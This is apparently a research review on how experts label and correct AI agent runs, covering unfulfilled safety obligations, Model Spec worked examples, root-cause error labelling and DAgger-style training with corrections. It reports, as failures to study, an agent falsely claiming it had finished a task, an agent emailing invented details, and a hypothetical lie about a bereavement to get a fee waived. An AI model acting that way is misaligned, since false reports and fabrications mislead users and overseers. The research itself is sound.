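An omission is harder to label because the trajectory contains no wrong step to mark. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added a "remember me" option to a web application's login. The agent stopped after passing the functional tests. It had done nothing forbidden, but had not made the server reject expired sessions, so old login cookies still worked. The paper uses the term *obligation* for a safety-critical action that the agent should have taken but did not.

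Unfulfilled obligations may be more common than forbidden actions. In one set of coding tasks, 56.92% of the working solutions by an agent based on GLM-5.3 had unfulfilled obligations, and 30.00% involved forbidden actions. An expert model, GPT-5.6-Sol, assigned these labels after the solutions had failed safety tests.

For their own test, ObligationBench, Feng and colleagues combined an expert model with human experts:

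1. Agents based on four different models attempted 1,000 software tasks, which gave 5,684 usable runs.
2. GPT-5.6-Sol searched these for runs that might contain obligations, and listed each missing action with its evidence.
3. The researchers repeated the tasks concerned until GPT-5.6-Sol found a run with nothing missing. This gave 360 candidates, half with obligations and half without.
4. Two software engineers with more than five years' experience independently reviewed and corrected the labels. They agreed on the complete list of obligations in 82.2% of cases, settled the others by discussion and discarded ambiguous ones.

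Of the resulting 240 runs, 120 have 339 obligations between them and 120 have none. The runs without obligations are needed to detect a monitor that always raises the alarm.

This procedure spared the engineers from reading thousands of runs, but they reviewed only what GPT-5.6-Sol passed on to them. If the model missed every obligation in a run at the second step, no human had a chance to find them. The test may therefore contain too few omissions that are hard for models to detect.

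Even so, existing models did poorly on it. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, found 48.97% of the obligations, and no model produced the complete and correct list for more than 10% of the runs that had any obligations. Models trained specifically to monitor safety found at most 5.60%, probably because their training focused on forbidden actions. Obligations that arose early were easier to miss. Five of the models found an average of 42.82% of the obligations when the first one arose within four actions of the end, compared with 25.48% when it arose more than sixteen actions before the end.

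Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Sol write 40,000 artificial runs with known omissions and trained a small model, ObligationGuard, on them. It found 57.52% of the obligations. Part of this gain could reflect a shared idea of what counts as an obligation, since GPT-5.6-Sol drafted the test labels, wrote the training data and judged whether answers matched. A second experiment is more convincing because its result came from running safety tests on the code. When an agent tried to finish one of 186 coding tasks, it received feedback from ObligationGuard on what was still missing. The share of solutions that worked and passed the safety tests rose from 6.5% to 15.1%, compared with 8.1% when the agent received a general reminder to check for safety problems.

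An expert correcting a trajectory should reread it from the end, checking what the agent created, opened or changed and whether it still had to close, delete or protect any of it. If it did, the correction adds the missing step instead of replacing an existing one.

### When the user expects a question

User expectations differ between people, and the same person expects different things for different purposes. OpenAI tries to capture some of these expectations with worked examples in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

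Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French news report on the update, describes several examples that an annotator could turn into labels. In one, a user who has asked the model to stop them from buying sweets on impulse later orders a chocolate dessert. The model should ask a single question and place the order if the user confirms. It should not ask if the same user orders cupcakes for their child's class, because that purchase is unrelated to the impulse that worried them. In another example, before booking a business trip to London, the model should propose limits, including a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and then stay within them even if exceeding them would benefit the user.

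The model also has to hand some decisions back to the user. For example, a user asks it to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means necessary, and customer service replies that only bereaved passengers qualify for a waiver. The model should tell the user that it has failed and ask whether they are willing to pay. It must not invent a death in the family to get the waiver.

Such expectations can be used to estimate the penalty for asking, which the Denver calculation assumed. A user who requested a check on impulse buying will probably welcome the question, so the penalty is close to zero. For the cupcakes the penalty is higher, and there is no doubt to resolve by asking. But the examples reflect OpenAI's view of what users want, not measurements of it. A firm labelling data for its own agent would do better to ask its customers, since people who book flights every week may want fewer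 confirmations than people who book once a year.

### Ranking standards that conflict

In the change-fee case, the user's instruction, the airline's rule and the duty to be honest conflict. The Model Spec handles such conflicts with a *chain of command*, which determines whose instructions prevail. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Following relevant social norms is a default, which suggests that it applies unless someone with the authority to override it asks for something else.

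An annotator can apply a ranking of this kind as a series of filters. Let $A_0$ be the set of actions the agent could take, and number the standards from the highest rank down. At each rank,

$$A_k = \{a \in A_{k-1} : a \text{ meets standard } k\}.$$

If none of the remaining actions meets a lower-ranked standard, the annotator skips that standard and keeps them all. In the change-fee example, the duty to be honest rules out inventing a bereavement, and the limits of the user's authorisation rule out paying the $150 without asking. Giving up silently would meet both standards but leave the user uninformed, so the best remaining action is to report the failure and ask.

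The filters work only if the annotator has understood each instruction correctly. A literal reading of "by any means necessary" would permit a lie. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the model to work out what people want and value rather than obey literally, and to use judgement where its understanding is incomplete. An annotator has to do the same before ranking anything, and should note the interpretation in the label so that a colleague can challenge it.

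No such judgement is necessary when people can state every fact, rule and priority in advance. *NormWorlds-CF* (2026) builds artificial cases from facts, rules and priorities stated this way, and a program calculates the correct answers, so no person or AI model has to label them. The labels are consistent even when rules conflict, but only because the cases contain no vague terms such as "large dog" and no ambiguous instructions.

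By contrast, OpenAI has removed most of the detailed style rules from its Model Spec, according to Infobae, on the grounds that the right style depends on the user's language, culture and preferences. That may suit users better, but it gives annotators fewer rules to check against, so they have to rely more on their own judgement. They also cannot assume that OpenAI's current models behave correctly. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

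Annotators therefore depend heavily on the worked examples. Mowshowitz (2026), in the commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that in many of the new examples several considerations support the same answer, so they do not teach anyone what to do in difficult cases. The invented bereavement has the same problem, because it would be dishonest, unfair to the airline and risky for the user. The example therefore does not show which of these concerns should take priority when they conflict. A guideline for annotators needs cases in which two standards call for different actions, along with the action the organisation prefers and the standard that took priority.

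## Finding the wrong step in an agent's run and writing the correction

Once the standard is clear, an expert can go through a failed run, find the step that caused the failure and write what the agent should have done instead. Suppose an agent has to add a row of monthly sales totals to a spreadsheet and draw a line chart of them, but the finished chart shows points with no lines between them. The last few actions may look sensible, so the expert has to work backwards from the chart to find the mistake.

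### From the failed result back to its cause

The chart comes from *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of why agents fail at desktop tasks. Six trained researchers from the team labelled 204 failed runs. Their software showed the task, the outcome and every step, including the agent's reasoning, its action, and the screen before and after. They first confirmed how the run had failed, then traced the failure back to the earliest step that introduced a new error, ignoring steps that went wrong only because of an earlier one.

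In the chart run, this was step 21. The agent's reasoning assumed that the chart type "Points and Lines" was already selected, but the screenshot showed "Points Only" highlighted. The agent then clicked through the rest of the chart wizard. The annotators recorded five things:

| Field | Entry for the chart run |
|---|---|
| Root-cause step | Step 21 |
| Error type | Perception: the agent misread something visible |
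| Evidence | The reasoning assumed "Points and Lines", but the screen showed "Points Only" |
| Correction | Select "Points and Lines" before continuing |
| Confidence | High |

The evidence has to be something another person can look up in the run. The confidence value reflects whether a different explanation remains plausible.

The type of error affects what the correction should teach. An agent makes a perception error when it misreads the screen, and an interaction error when it has chosen what to do but clicks in the wrong place or in the wrong way. Reasoning errors include ignoring a constraint, leaving out part of the task and stopping too early. They caused 110 of the 204 failures, compared with 36 for perception and 25 for interaction. In another 20 cases the task was impossible, and the agent should have reported that. In 10 cases the task description or its grading was ambiguous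 or wrong, as it was in some τ-bench airline tasks.

The list of error types should be fixed before labelling starts. Zhang and colleagues also had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, build its own list as it worked through the runs. Given the runs in four orders, the model produced four lists that shared no subtype names. Only one ordering covered all 144 runs, and by the end its list had reached 40 subtypes and was still growing.

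Two researchers labelled each run. Before discussing it, they chose the same step in 85.8% of cases and the same broad error type in 94.6%. These rates may be too high, because both researchers could see a model's proposed diagnosis, which may have drawn them towards the same answer. On the largest group of runs, the best model picked the human-labelled step in only 29.2% of cases.

### Errors that surface many steps later

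An annotator who starts from the first visible error can easily label the wrong step. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, examined 619 failed runs by six agents on long tasks that often involved several applications. They define the root cause as the earliest action that the agent did not undo and without which the task could still have been completed. If $t_r$ is the step of the root cause and $t_e$ the first step at which the error becomes explicit in the record, the delay is

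$$h = t_e - t_r.$$

The median delay was 17 steps. In 78.1% of cases it was three steps or more, and in 60.0% the error became explicit only at the final step of the run.

In one run, a user asked for his usual order from a restaurant. The agent failed to open his order history at step 3 and carried on. The mistake surfaced at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. An annotator could improve the ending by replacing the false report with an honest one, but that correction would not teach the agent to find out what the usual order was.

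The definition also excludes errors that didn't cause the failure, such as opening the wrong menu and closing it again. Deciding whether the agent could still have completed the task is a counterfactual judgement. Ten graduate students in AI labelled the failures for Hu and colleagues, helped by software that compared each run with the correct values and proposed a root cause. Hu and colleagues had built the tasks so that they knew the correct value at every stage, but experts in most fields have no such list.

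Other collections of errors look very different. AgentNet contains recordings of people doing desktop tasks, with their mistakes left in. *GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) inserts artificial errors into successful recordings of phone use. Hu and colleagues sampled 100 trajectories from each and labelled them the same way as their own. In the table, execution errors are mistakes in carrying out an action, such as clicking the wrong button or mistyping a value.

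| Source of the errors | Share that were execution errors | Average length | Delay before the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' own failures | 19.1% | 59.7 steps | Median of 17 steps |
| People's recordings (AgentNet) | 84.3% | 18.8 steps | At most one step |
| Inserted errors (GUI-Reflection) | 71.2% | 3.8 steps | None |

People who record a task know what they are trying to do, so their mistakes are mostly misplaced clicks, typing errors and wrong menus. The agents more often misread the situation or planned badly, and these two kinds of error made up 57.3% of the root causes of their failures. Corrections based on human slips or inserted errors will therefore mostly teach an agent to retry a bad click, although bad clicks were not the usual cause of these agents' failures.

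The difference in delay is less clear-cut. A run of four steps cannot contain a delay of 17 steps. AgentNet's errors are found by comparing the screen before and after each step, which can only catch errors that show immediately. Hu and colleagues also chained tasks together so that later steps depended on earlier results, which gives an error more room to spread. Their median of 17 therefore describes long, connected tasks and should not be expected in short ones. Their agreement figures cover whether a run completed its task, not which step was the root cause.

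### Writing the right step and the recovery

Once the annotator has found the wrong step, there are two things to write. One is what the agent should have done at that step. The other is what it should do next if it has already made the mistake. Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-TARS*, asked human annotators for both. Their agent operates computers and phones from screenshots, and writes a short "thought" before each action. If an error occurs at step $\tau$, and $h_\tau$ is everything the agent has seen and done up to its decision at that step, the annotator supplies

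$$\text{correction:}\quad h_\tau \;\rightarrow\; (\text{thought}^*_\tau,\; a^*_\tau)$$

$$\text{recovery:}\quad (h_\tau,\; a_\tau,\; o_{\tau+1}) \;\rightarrow\; (\text{thought}^*_{\tau+1},\; a^*_{\tau+1}).$$

The asterisks mark what the annotator writes. In one example, the agent meant to bookmark a web page but clicked the button that closes it. The correction is to click the bookmark button. The recovery starts after the page has closed, and the annotator must write a thought acknowledging the mistake and an action that reopens the page so the agent can try again. The wrong click $a_\tau$ stays in the recovery example as history, but the agent does not learn to copy it because it is trained to produce only the steps the annotator wrote.

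Neither example uses the rest of the original run. The later screenshots all follow from the wrong click, which closed the page, so they don't show what would have happened after the corrected action. Someone would have to carry out that action to find out. For part of their other data, Qin and colleagues use a simpler method in which a reviewer finds the step where the error occurs, discards everything after it and keeps the valid beginning.

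The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent for phones, tablets and car displays. The report's rule for annotators is to replay a failed run, find the *first key error* and label only that step. An early wrong tap puts the agent on the wrong page, and most of its later errors follow from that. Labelling them too would cost more and draw attention away from the cause. Each sample contains the task, the number of the wrong step, the screenshot, the earlier actions, the agent's own action, the error type, the corrected action, a short reason and the result of a quality check. Some failures come from logs of real use, so the developers remove names, account details, phone numbers and order numbers before annotators see the logs.

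Even under this rule, a run can contain more than one error worth correcting. In *CUADebug*, researchers restarted Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 144 of its failed runs, one step before the human-labelled root cause. The agent completed 31.9% of the tasks when given the human diagnosis and correction, and 13.9% when given only the history of its earlier attempt. The instructions also differed in format, so the diagnosis may not explain the whole difference. With the human diagnosis, the agent avoided its original error in 75 runs but made a new critical error in 46 of them. Developers therefore need to run the corrected agent again and label whatever fails next, as Xiaomi's team does.

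### Who writes the recovery, and what it needs

In UI-TARS, people write the recovery step. Xiaomi's team leaves most of this work to a teacher model, which scores every step the agent takes. After several low scores in a row, the teacher takes control for a limited number of steps, brings the agent back to a workable path and returns control. The record marks whether the teacher or the agent carried out each step.

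Wu and colleagues create their initial recovery data without human annotators or real mistakes. One technique changes the goal of a successful recording so that a correct step becomes a wrong one. In an invented example, a recording of someone opening the Wi-Fi settings becomes a failed attempt to turn on Bluetooth. The other technique inserts an action that has no effect, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page. An AI model then writes the agent's realisation that something went wrong, followed by a step back or a direct correction. This produces many examples at low cost, but the agent always notices its mistake at the next step, so it gets no practice at finding errors it made many steps earlier.

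Recovery also takes more than noticing the error. Hu and colleagues had agents resume their own failed runs at various points after the root cause, without telling them that anything was wrong. Even with three attempts per case, no agent completed more than 25.5% of the tasks from any of these points. On average, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent recognised the inherited error and 12.2% when it did not. Agents often identified a problem but repaired only some of the damage or none of it. A recovery label should therefore continue until the agent has found the affected data, corrected it and returned to the task, which may take many more steps than the single step in UI-TARS.

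Recoveries, like other labels, may rely only on information the agent has. The agents in this experiment could see only their 20 most recent screenshots. If a document the agent misread is no longer among them, the label should have the agent reopen it and check, instead of stating what the mistake was. For its training data, *CUA-Recovery* had a model write recoveries using hints about where the error was. A program kept the first recovery that completed the task, and the researchers then removed the hints and checked the text for anything that came from them.

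Some mistakes cannot be undone. One agent emailed a colleague a project summary containing details it had invented, without ever opening the project document. An expert could not write a step that unsends the email, so the best recovery would be to read the document and send a correction. In other cases the agent should stop. Xiaomi's team collected about 5,000 examples of interruptions such as expired logins, payment checks and network errors. When a step needs a person, such as a test to prove the user is human, the agent learns to return control to the user. When an advertisement blocks the screen, it learns to close it and continue.

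### Why people find it hard to label steps they did not take

Robotics researchers encountered the difficulty people have in correcting an agent's actions years before language-model agents existed. In a training method called DAgger, the robot acts, and an expert then names the right action for every situation the robot reached. This assumes that the expert can tell what to do in a situation created by the robot's actions rather than their own. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested this assumption with ten students familiar with robotics.

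The students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. In *human-centric* sampling, they steered the arm with a game controller for 60 demonstrations. In *robot-centric* sampling, they steered it for 20 demonstrations and then labelled 40 attempts by the robot. To label each attempt, they watched it on video at half speed and used a mouse to indicate how far the arm should have turned and extended. The resulting policies succeeded in about 60% of tests with human-centric sampling and 40% with robot-centric sampling.

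Laskey and colleagues looked for the reason by asking five of the students to steer the arm again and then label their own runs through the video interface. If the students could have expressed what they wanted, their labels would have matched their steering, but the correlation between the two was 0.60 for turning and only 0.22 for extending. Someone labelling a video has to imagine the effect of each action instead of seeing it and constantly adjusting, as they would while steering.

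The robot's mistakes also made the task harder by taking the arm to places where it had to back up or change direction sharply, which the students' own demonstrations rarely required. The experiment does not show how much of the 20-point gap came from this and how much from poor labels. In 100 simulated grid worlds, where software supplied the labels, the two methods did equally well when the learner was flexible enough, and robot-centric sampling did better when the learner was a simple linear model. Labelling after the fact is therefore not inferior in principle, but this small study gives good reason to doubt that people can do it accurately for continuous movements.

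An expert may also respond differently to the same situation the second time, because people act on their memory as well as on what is in front of them (*Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations*, 2022).

### Letting the expert take control

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, responded by putting the expert back in control. In one version of the original method, a weighted coin toss decides at each moment whether the vehicle follows the person or the policy. The person turns the wheel and the car responds only some of the time, which feels like a delay and can lead to overcorrection. In HG-DAgger, the policy drives until the person sees it getting into danger. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The system records labels only during the takeover:

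$$\mathcal{D} = \{(o_t,\, a_t^{\text{human}}) : \text{the human is in control at step } t\}.$$

The task was to steer between parked cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, the new method learned faster and more steadily than either DAgger or behaviour cloning. In a test with a real car and simulated obstacles, its policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that the road test was too small to be conclusive.

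The moment of takeover was also a useful label. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the researchers recorded how much the networks disagreed whenever the person intervened. They used these records to calculate a threshold for dangerous uncertainty. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started above the threshold as when it started below it.

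Takeover works only if the expert can recognise danger and react quickly, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. An expert can see a car drifting towards the edge of the road, but an agent's mistake, such as copying the wrong number into a spreadsheet, may not become visible for many steps. A person who steps in only then will demonstrate how to repair the mistake but not how to avoid it. Later robotics research also tried to spare the person from watching constantly. *Budget-aware* methods such as *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) use the novelty and risk of a situation to decide when the human should step in.

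UI-TARS and Xiaomi went back to having annotators label runs after the fact, but the work is easier than it was for the students in the robot study. The annotators can pause a run and inspect each screen for as long as they like. They usually have to name a button or some text instead of an angle, and they label one or two steps instead of the whole run. They still don't see what their correction would have led to unless somebody runs it. Xiaomi's system also still uses takeover, but with a teacher model instead of a person.

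### Choosing how to correct a run

An expert can also ignore the agent's attempt and replace the whole run by doing the task again from the start. It's important to do the task, because an expert who only writes down the steps has to guess what the screen would have shown after each one. The table compares redoing the task with the other ways of correcting a run.

| Method | What the expert does | What the record then contains |
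|---|---|---|
| Stepwise relabelling | Names the right action for every situation the agent reached, without seeing the effect | The agent's own situations, including those its mistakes created, each with an untested action |
| Correcting the first key error | Traces the failure to its cause and replaces one step, sometimes adding a recovery step | The history up to the error, the wrong action and the right one, with a reason |
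| Takeover | Watches the agent live, steps in, brings it back and returns control | Tested actions that lead out of trouble, but often not the action that would have prevented it |
| Full rewriting | Carries out the whole task again | A complete run with real results, but none of the agent's mistakes |

For the chart, stepwise relabelling would require an annotator to judge up to 50 steps, many of them in a wizard where the agent had already made the wrong choice. Takeover would require someone to notice at step 21 that the wrong chart type was highlighted, which the agent had missed. Rewriting would produce a correct chart, but the rewritten run used for training would leave out the moment when the agent should have checked the selection. Correcting step 21 requires only one new action, but the annotator has to find that step first, and someone should then rerun the task to confirm that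 the lines appear.

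## Training on expert corrections

Corrections usually take more work to collect than demonstrations, because somebody has to run the agent and then review what it did. They are worth the extra work only if an agent trained on them does better than one trained only to copy an expert. The mathematical argument for corrections is based on how a copying agent's mistakes add up. Experiments also support corrections, but those with language-model agents have used labels from AI models and programs rather than people.

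### How DAgger works

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, the method behind the experiment in which students labelled a robot arm's attempts. The name is short for "dataset aggregation". Training usually proceeds as follows:

1. The expert does the task, and the developers train a first policy on the recordings by behaviour cloning.
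2. The current policy does the task. In round $i$, the expert may take each step instead with probability $\beta_i$.
3. The expert names the action they would have taken in every situation that came up.
4. The developers add these labels to those from all earlier rounds and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After $N$ rounds, they keep the policy that does best in validation tests.

In the simplest version, the expert acts only in the first round and afterwards just labels. The collection then fills with situations the agent gets itself into, including ones a skilled person would never reach.

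Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a floating track, where a steering mistake can send the kart over the edge. A human expert supplied the correct joystick position for each image. Training on more of the expert's own laps did not help, because the laps were very similar. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off the track.

In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state. The cloned agent often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations never included what to do when standing right next to one.

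### How mistakes add up

Suppose a task has $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for a mistake. Let $J$ be the expected total cost, so that lower is better, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert. A cloned policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert at a rate $\epsilon$, measured in situations that the *expert* reaches. Its cost then satisfies

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

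One factor of $T$ appears because the policy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake. The other appears because that mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations, where the policy can err on every remaining step.

Take $T = 50$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the agent would make $50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$ of them per run on average. The bound allows an extra cost of $50^2 \times 0.01 = 25$, or half the run. This is a worst case, but the growth is real in some tasks. Ross and colleagues cite a prediction problem in which each output depends on the previous one, so a mistake carries over until another mistake cancels it. The expected number of mistakes is

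$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2},$$

which comes to about 9.4 for these values.

With DAgger, at least one of the trained policies $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

The last term does not grow with $T$. The error rate $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest that any single available policy could have achieved across the situations encountered in training. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. For example, $u$ is small if the wrong action is opening the wrong menu and large if it is cancelling the wrong flight.

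For a 50-step run with $u = 1$ and $\epsilon_N = 0.01$, the part of the bound that grows with $T$ is 0.5, compared with 25 for cloning. If one mistake can set the agent back 10 steps, $u$ is 10 and that part rises to 5. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, $u$ is 50 and that part reaches 25, so the advantage over cloning disappears.

The result requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$, the expert's share of the steps to fall towards zero, and the training loss to be strongly convex, which it generally isn't for neural networks. The two error rates also refer to different situations. An agent that matches the expert 99% of the time on the expert's own runs may do worse in the situations its own mistakes create, in which case $\epsilon_N$ is higher than $\epsilon$. If the expert acts on facts hidden from the agent, the imitation gap keeps $\epsilon_N$ high however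 many rounds of labelling there are.

### How much of the advantage is real

Later work has shown that cloning is often better than the squared term suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss given at the start of this report. They assumed that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly, and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. With $n$ demonstrations and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the extra cost is then at most about

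$$\frac{T \ln|\Pi|}{n},$$

which grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$.

A candidate policy that departs from the expert somewhere in 10% of runs has a $0.9^{100}$ chance, or about 1 in 38,000, of matching 100 recorded runs perfectly. Training that selects a policy matching all 100 runs will therefore almost certainly reject this one, whether the runs have 10 steps or 1,000.

Foster and colleagues also proved that methods such as DAgger cannot improve on this without further assumptions, if one counts the runs the expert demonstrates or labels. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) had already reached a similar conclusion for the worst case. But people rarely act the same way every time, and Foster and colleagues found that growth with $T^2$ can be unavoidable for experts who vary. They also think that interactive labelling probably has practical benefits, and that the assumptions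 used in theory are too coarse to capture them.

The comparison changes again if one counts labelled *steps*. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, analysed a version of DAgger in which the expert labels only one step from each run. Suppose such a label costs $C$ times as much as one step of a demonstration. Ignoring constants, corrections give the better guarantee for the same money if

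$$C < \frac{R}{u},$$

where $R$ is the most that a whole run can cost. In the 50-step example, a correction could cost up to about 50 times as much as a demonstrated step if $u = 1$, but only 5 times as much if $u = 10$.

Li and Zhang tested their method on four simulated movement tasks, with trained networks as the experts. On several of the tasks, it matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labelled steps. This supports having annotators find one decisive error and correct only that, provided the mistakes are recoverable.

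### Letting an expert model finish the run

Language-model agents drift away from the experts they copy. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured this in agents that fix software bugs. They converted the history of each run into a list of numbers and compared the expert, turn by turn, with students trained on its runs. The difference shrank slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which the teacher assigned lower and lower probability to the student's text as a run went on, and longer training did not fix this.

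Labelling every step, as DAgger does, suits such agents poorly. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) points out that it often becomes clear only much later whether an action was right, and that DAgger assumes the teacher is always right. The paper instead proposes that the teacher correct the student's first error and let the student continue from there.

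In Lauffer and colleagues' *on-policy expert corrections*, a student model starts the task, and an expert model takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and finishes the run. The expert sees the earlier turns in its own format, with no hint that another model produced them. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, and the expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it. The researchers kept only runs that passed all the software tests and trained the student only on the expert's part.

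This procedure loses DAgger's guarantee, which depends on labels for the situations the student itself reaches. Only the expert's first step after the switch meets that condition directly, because the expert has helped to create the situations that follow. But the run reaches an end, so the tests can show whether the expert's actions worked, whereas in DAgger most of the actions the expert names are never carried out. Training also takes less compute, because all the expert's steps in a run share one history.

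The larger student had 32 billion parameters, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was its expert. The table shows the share of tasks the student solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| Training data for the 32B student | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 expert corrections and 961 complete expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 expert corrections and 2,000 complete expert runs | 40.0% |
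| As above, but also training on the student's own steps | 31.8% |
| As above, but without removing repetitive runs (student's steps excluded) | 36.4% |

When corrections replaced about a third of the complete expert runs, with the total number of runs almost unchanged, the student solved 20 more tasks. Also training the student on its own part of each run removed nearly all the benefit, but it made no difference for a smaller student with 7 billion parameters.

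Removing repetitive runs made a surprisingly large difference. The filter rejected runs in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. It removed only 3.6% of the larger student's runs and 8.5% of the smaller one's. Without the filter, training lowered the share of tasks the smaller student solved on SWE-bench Lite, a related test, from 13.3% to 11%. All the rejected runs had passed the software tests, so passing was again no guarantee that a run was a good training example.

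The best moment for the switch remains unclear. Students trained on early, middle and late switches solved 31%, 32.4% and 32.6% of tasks. The first and last figures differ by eight tasks out of 500.

### Labelling every turn with a teacher model

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, they chose at random whether the student or a teacher model acted. The label was always the action the teacher chose, even when the student acted. The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model, and the students had 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each of the five rounds covered 512 tasks.

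The teacher took every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the last three. DAgger's guarantee requires this share to approach zero, so it does not apply here either. The researchers kept the teacher involved because a weak student acting alone soon gets stuck, and it learns little from labels on a run that has no hope of succeeding.

They compared the result with several other ways of training on software problems. The figures are percentages of 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

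| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Copying successful teacher runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| Student acts alone and learns to match the teacher's word probabilities | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts and teacher finishes, with teacher labels throughout | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Student and teacher take turns at random, with teacher labels throughout | 27.3 | 29.8 |

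Some of these comparisons are uneven. Reinforcement learning used a smaller set of 293 tasks. The copying students trained on 684 successful runs, while the DAgger students could draw on up to 2,560 runs, excluding only those without a valid submission. But the 4B student still did better with DAgger than with copying when both methods used the same number of training samples. On a 100-task subset, the DAgger student reached 26%, while the copying student peaked at 20%.

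The two studies do not settle whether taking turns is better than handing over once. Taking turns also looks better in the table, but Li and colleagues did not discard handover runs that failed the software tests, so their version of handover lacks the main advantage of on-policy expert corrections.

### Explaining the mistake as well as correcting it

A corrected action shows an agent what to do but not what was wrong with its own choice. Zeng and colleagues tested whether adding an explanation helps. In their method, *critique-augmented agentic fine-tuning* (CAFT), an expert model with access to the answer key reviews customer-service and shopping runs.

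The student attempts each training task 16 times, and the expert model judges every turn. If $h_t$ is the history before turn $t$ and $a_t$ the student's action, the training examples are

$$\text{correct turn:}\quad h_t \rightarrow a_t$$

$$\text{incorrect turn:}\quad (h_t,\; a_t,\; \text{flag}) \rightarrow (c_t,\; \tilde a_t).$$

The flag is a fixed message telling the student that a coach considers its last action a mistake. The student then learns to write the critique $c_t$ and the corrected action $\tilde a_t$. For the employee's ineligible cancellation, an expert might write "I cancelled a ticket that met none of the conditions", followed by the message that explains the refusal. Experts write the critiques in the first person so that the student can produce them as its own words. In testing, the agent does the task without a coach.

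In the customer-service tasks, the expert model marked turns as incorrect too readily, so the researchers had it state whether each turn mattered to the outcome. They also told it to pass any turn it was unsure about, and trained only on turns that mattered.

The experiment compared four kinds of training that used the same runs and expert labels and differed only in how they treated the incorrect turns. The table gives success rates in percent, and "service" combines the airline and retail tasks of $\tau^2$-Bench.

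| Task and student | Before training | Critique and correction | Critique only | Correction, mistake kept | Correction, mistake removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 46.6 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| Service, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 49.3 | 49.7 |
| Service, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| Service, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 | 52.1 |
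| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 55.9 | 54.6 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 59.2 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 61.0 | 60.4 | 57.9 | 59.6 |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 58.9 | 54.8 | 37.1 | 31.6 |

In all eight settings, training on the critique and correction together beat the usual method, which replaces the mistake with the corrected action. The average gain was 8.4 percentage points, or 5.6 without Nemotron in WebShop, where the gain was 27.3 points.

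Training on critiques alone also beat training on corrections alone in every setting, by 5.0 points on average when both included the mistake. This is surprising because the critique-only students never trained on the right action for the turns they got wrong. A plausible explanation is that a critique often states a rule that applies to many cases, such as checking a ticket's conditions before cancelling, while a corrected action applies to only one. Zeng and colleagues leave the theoretical explanation open.

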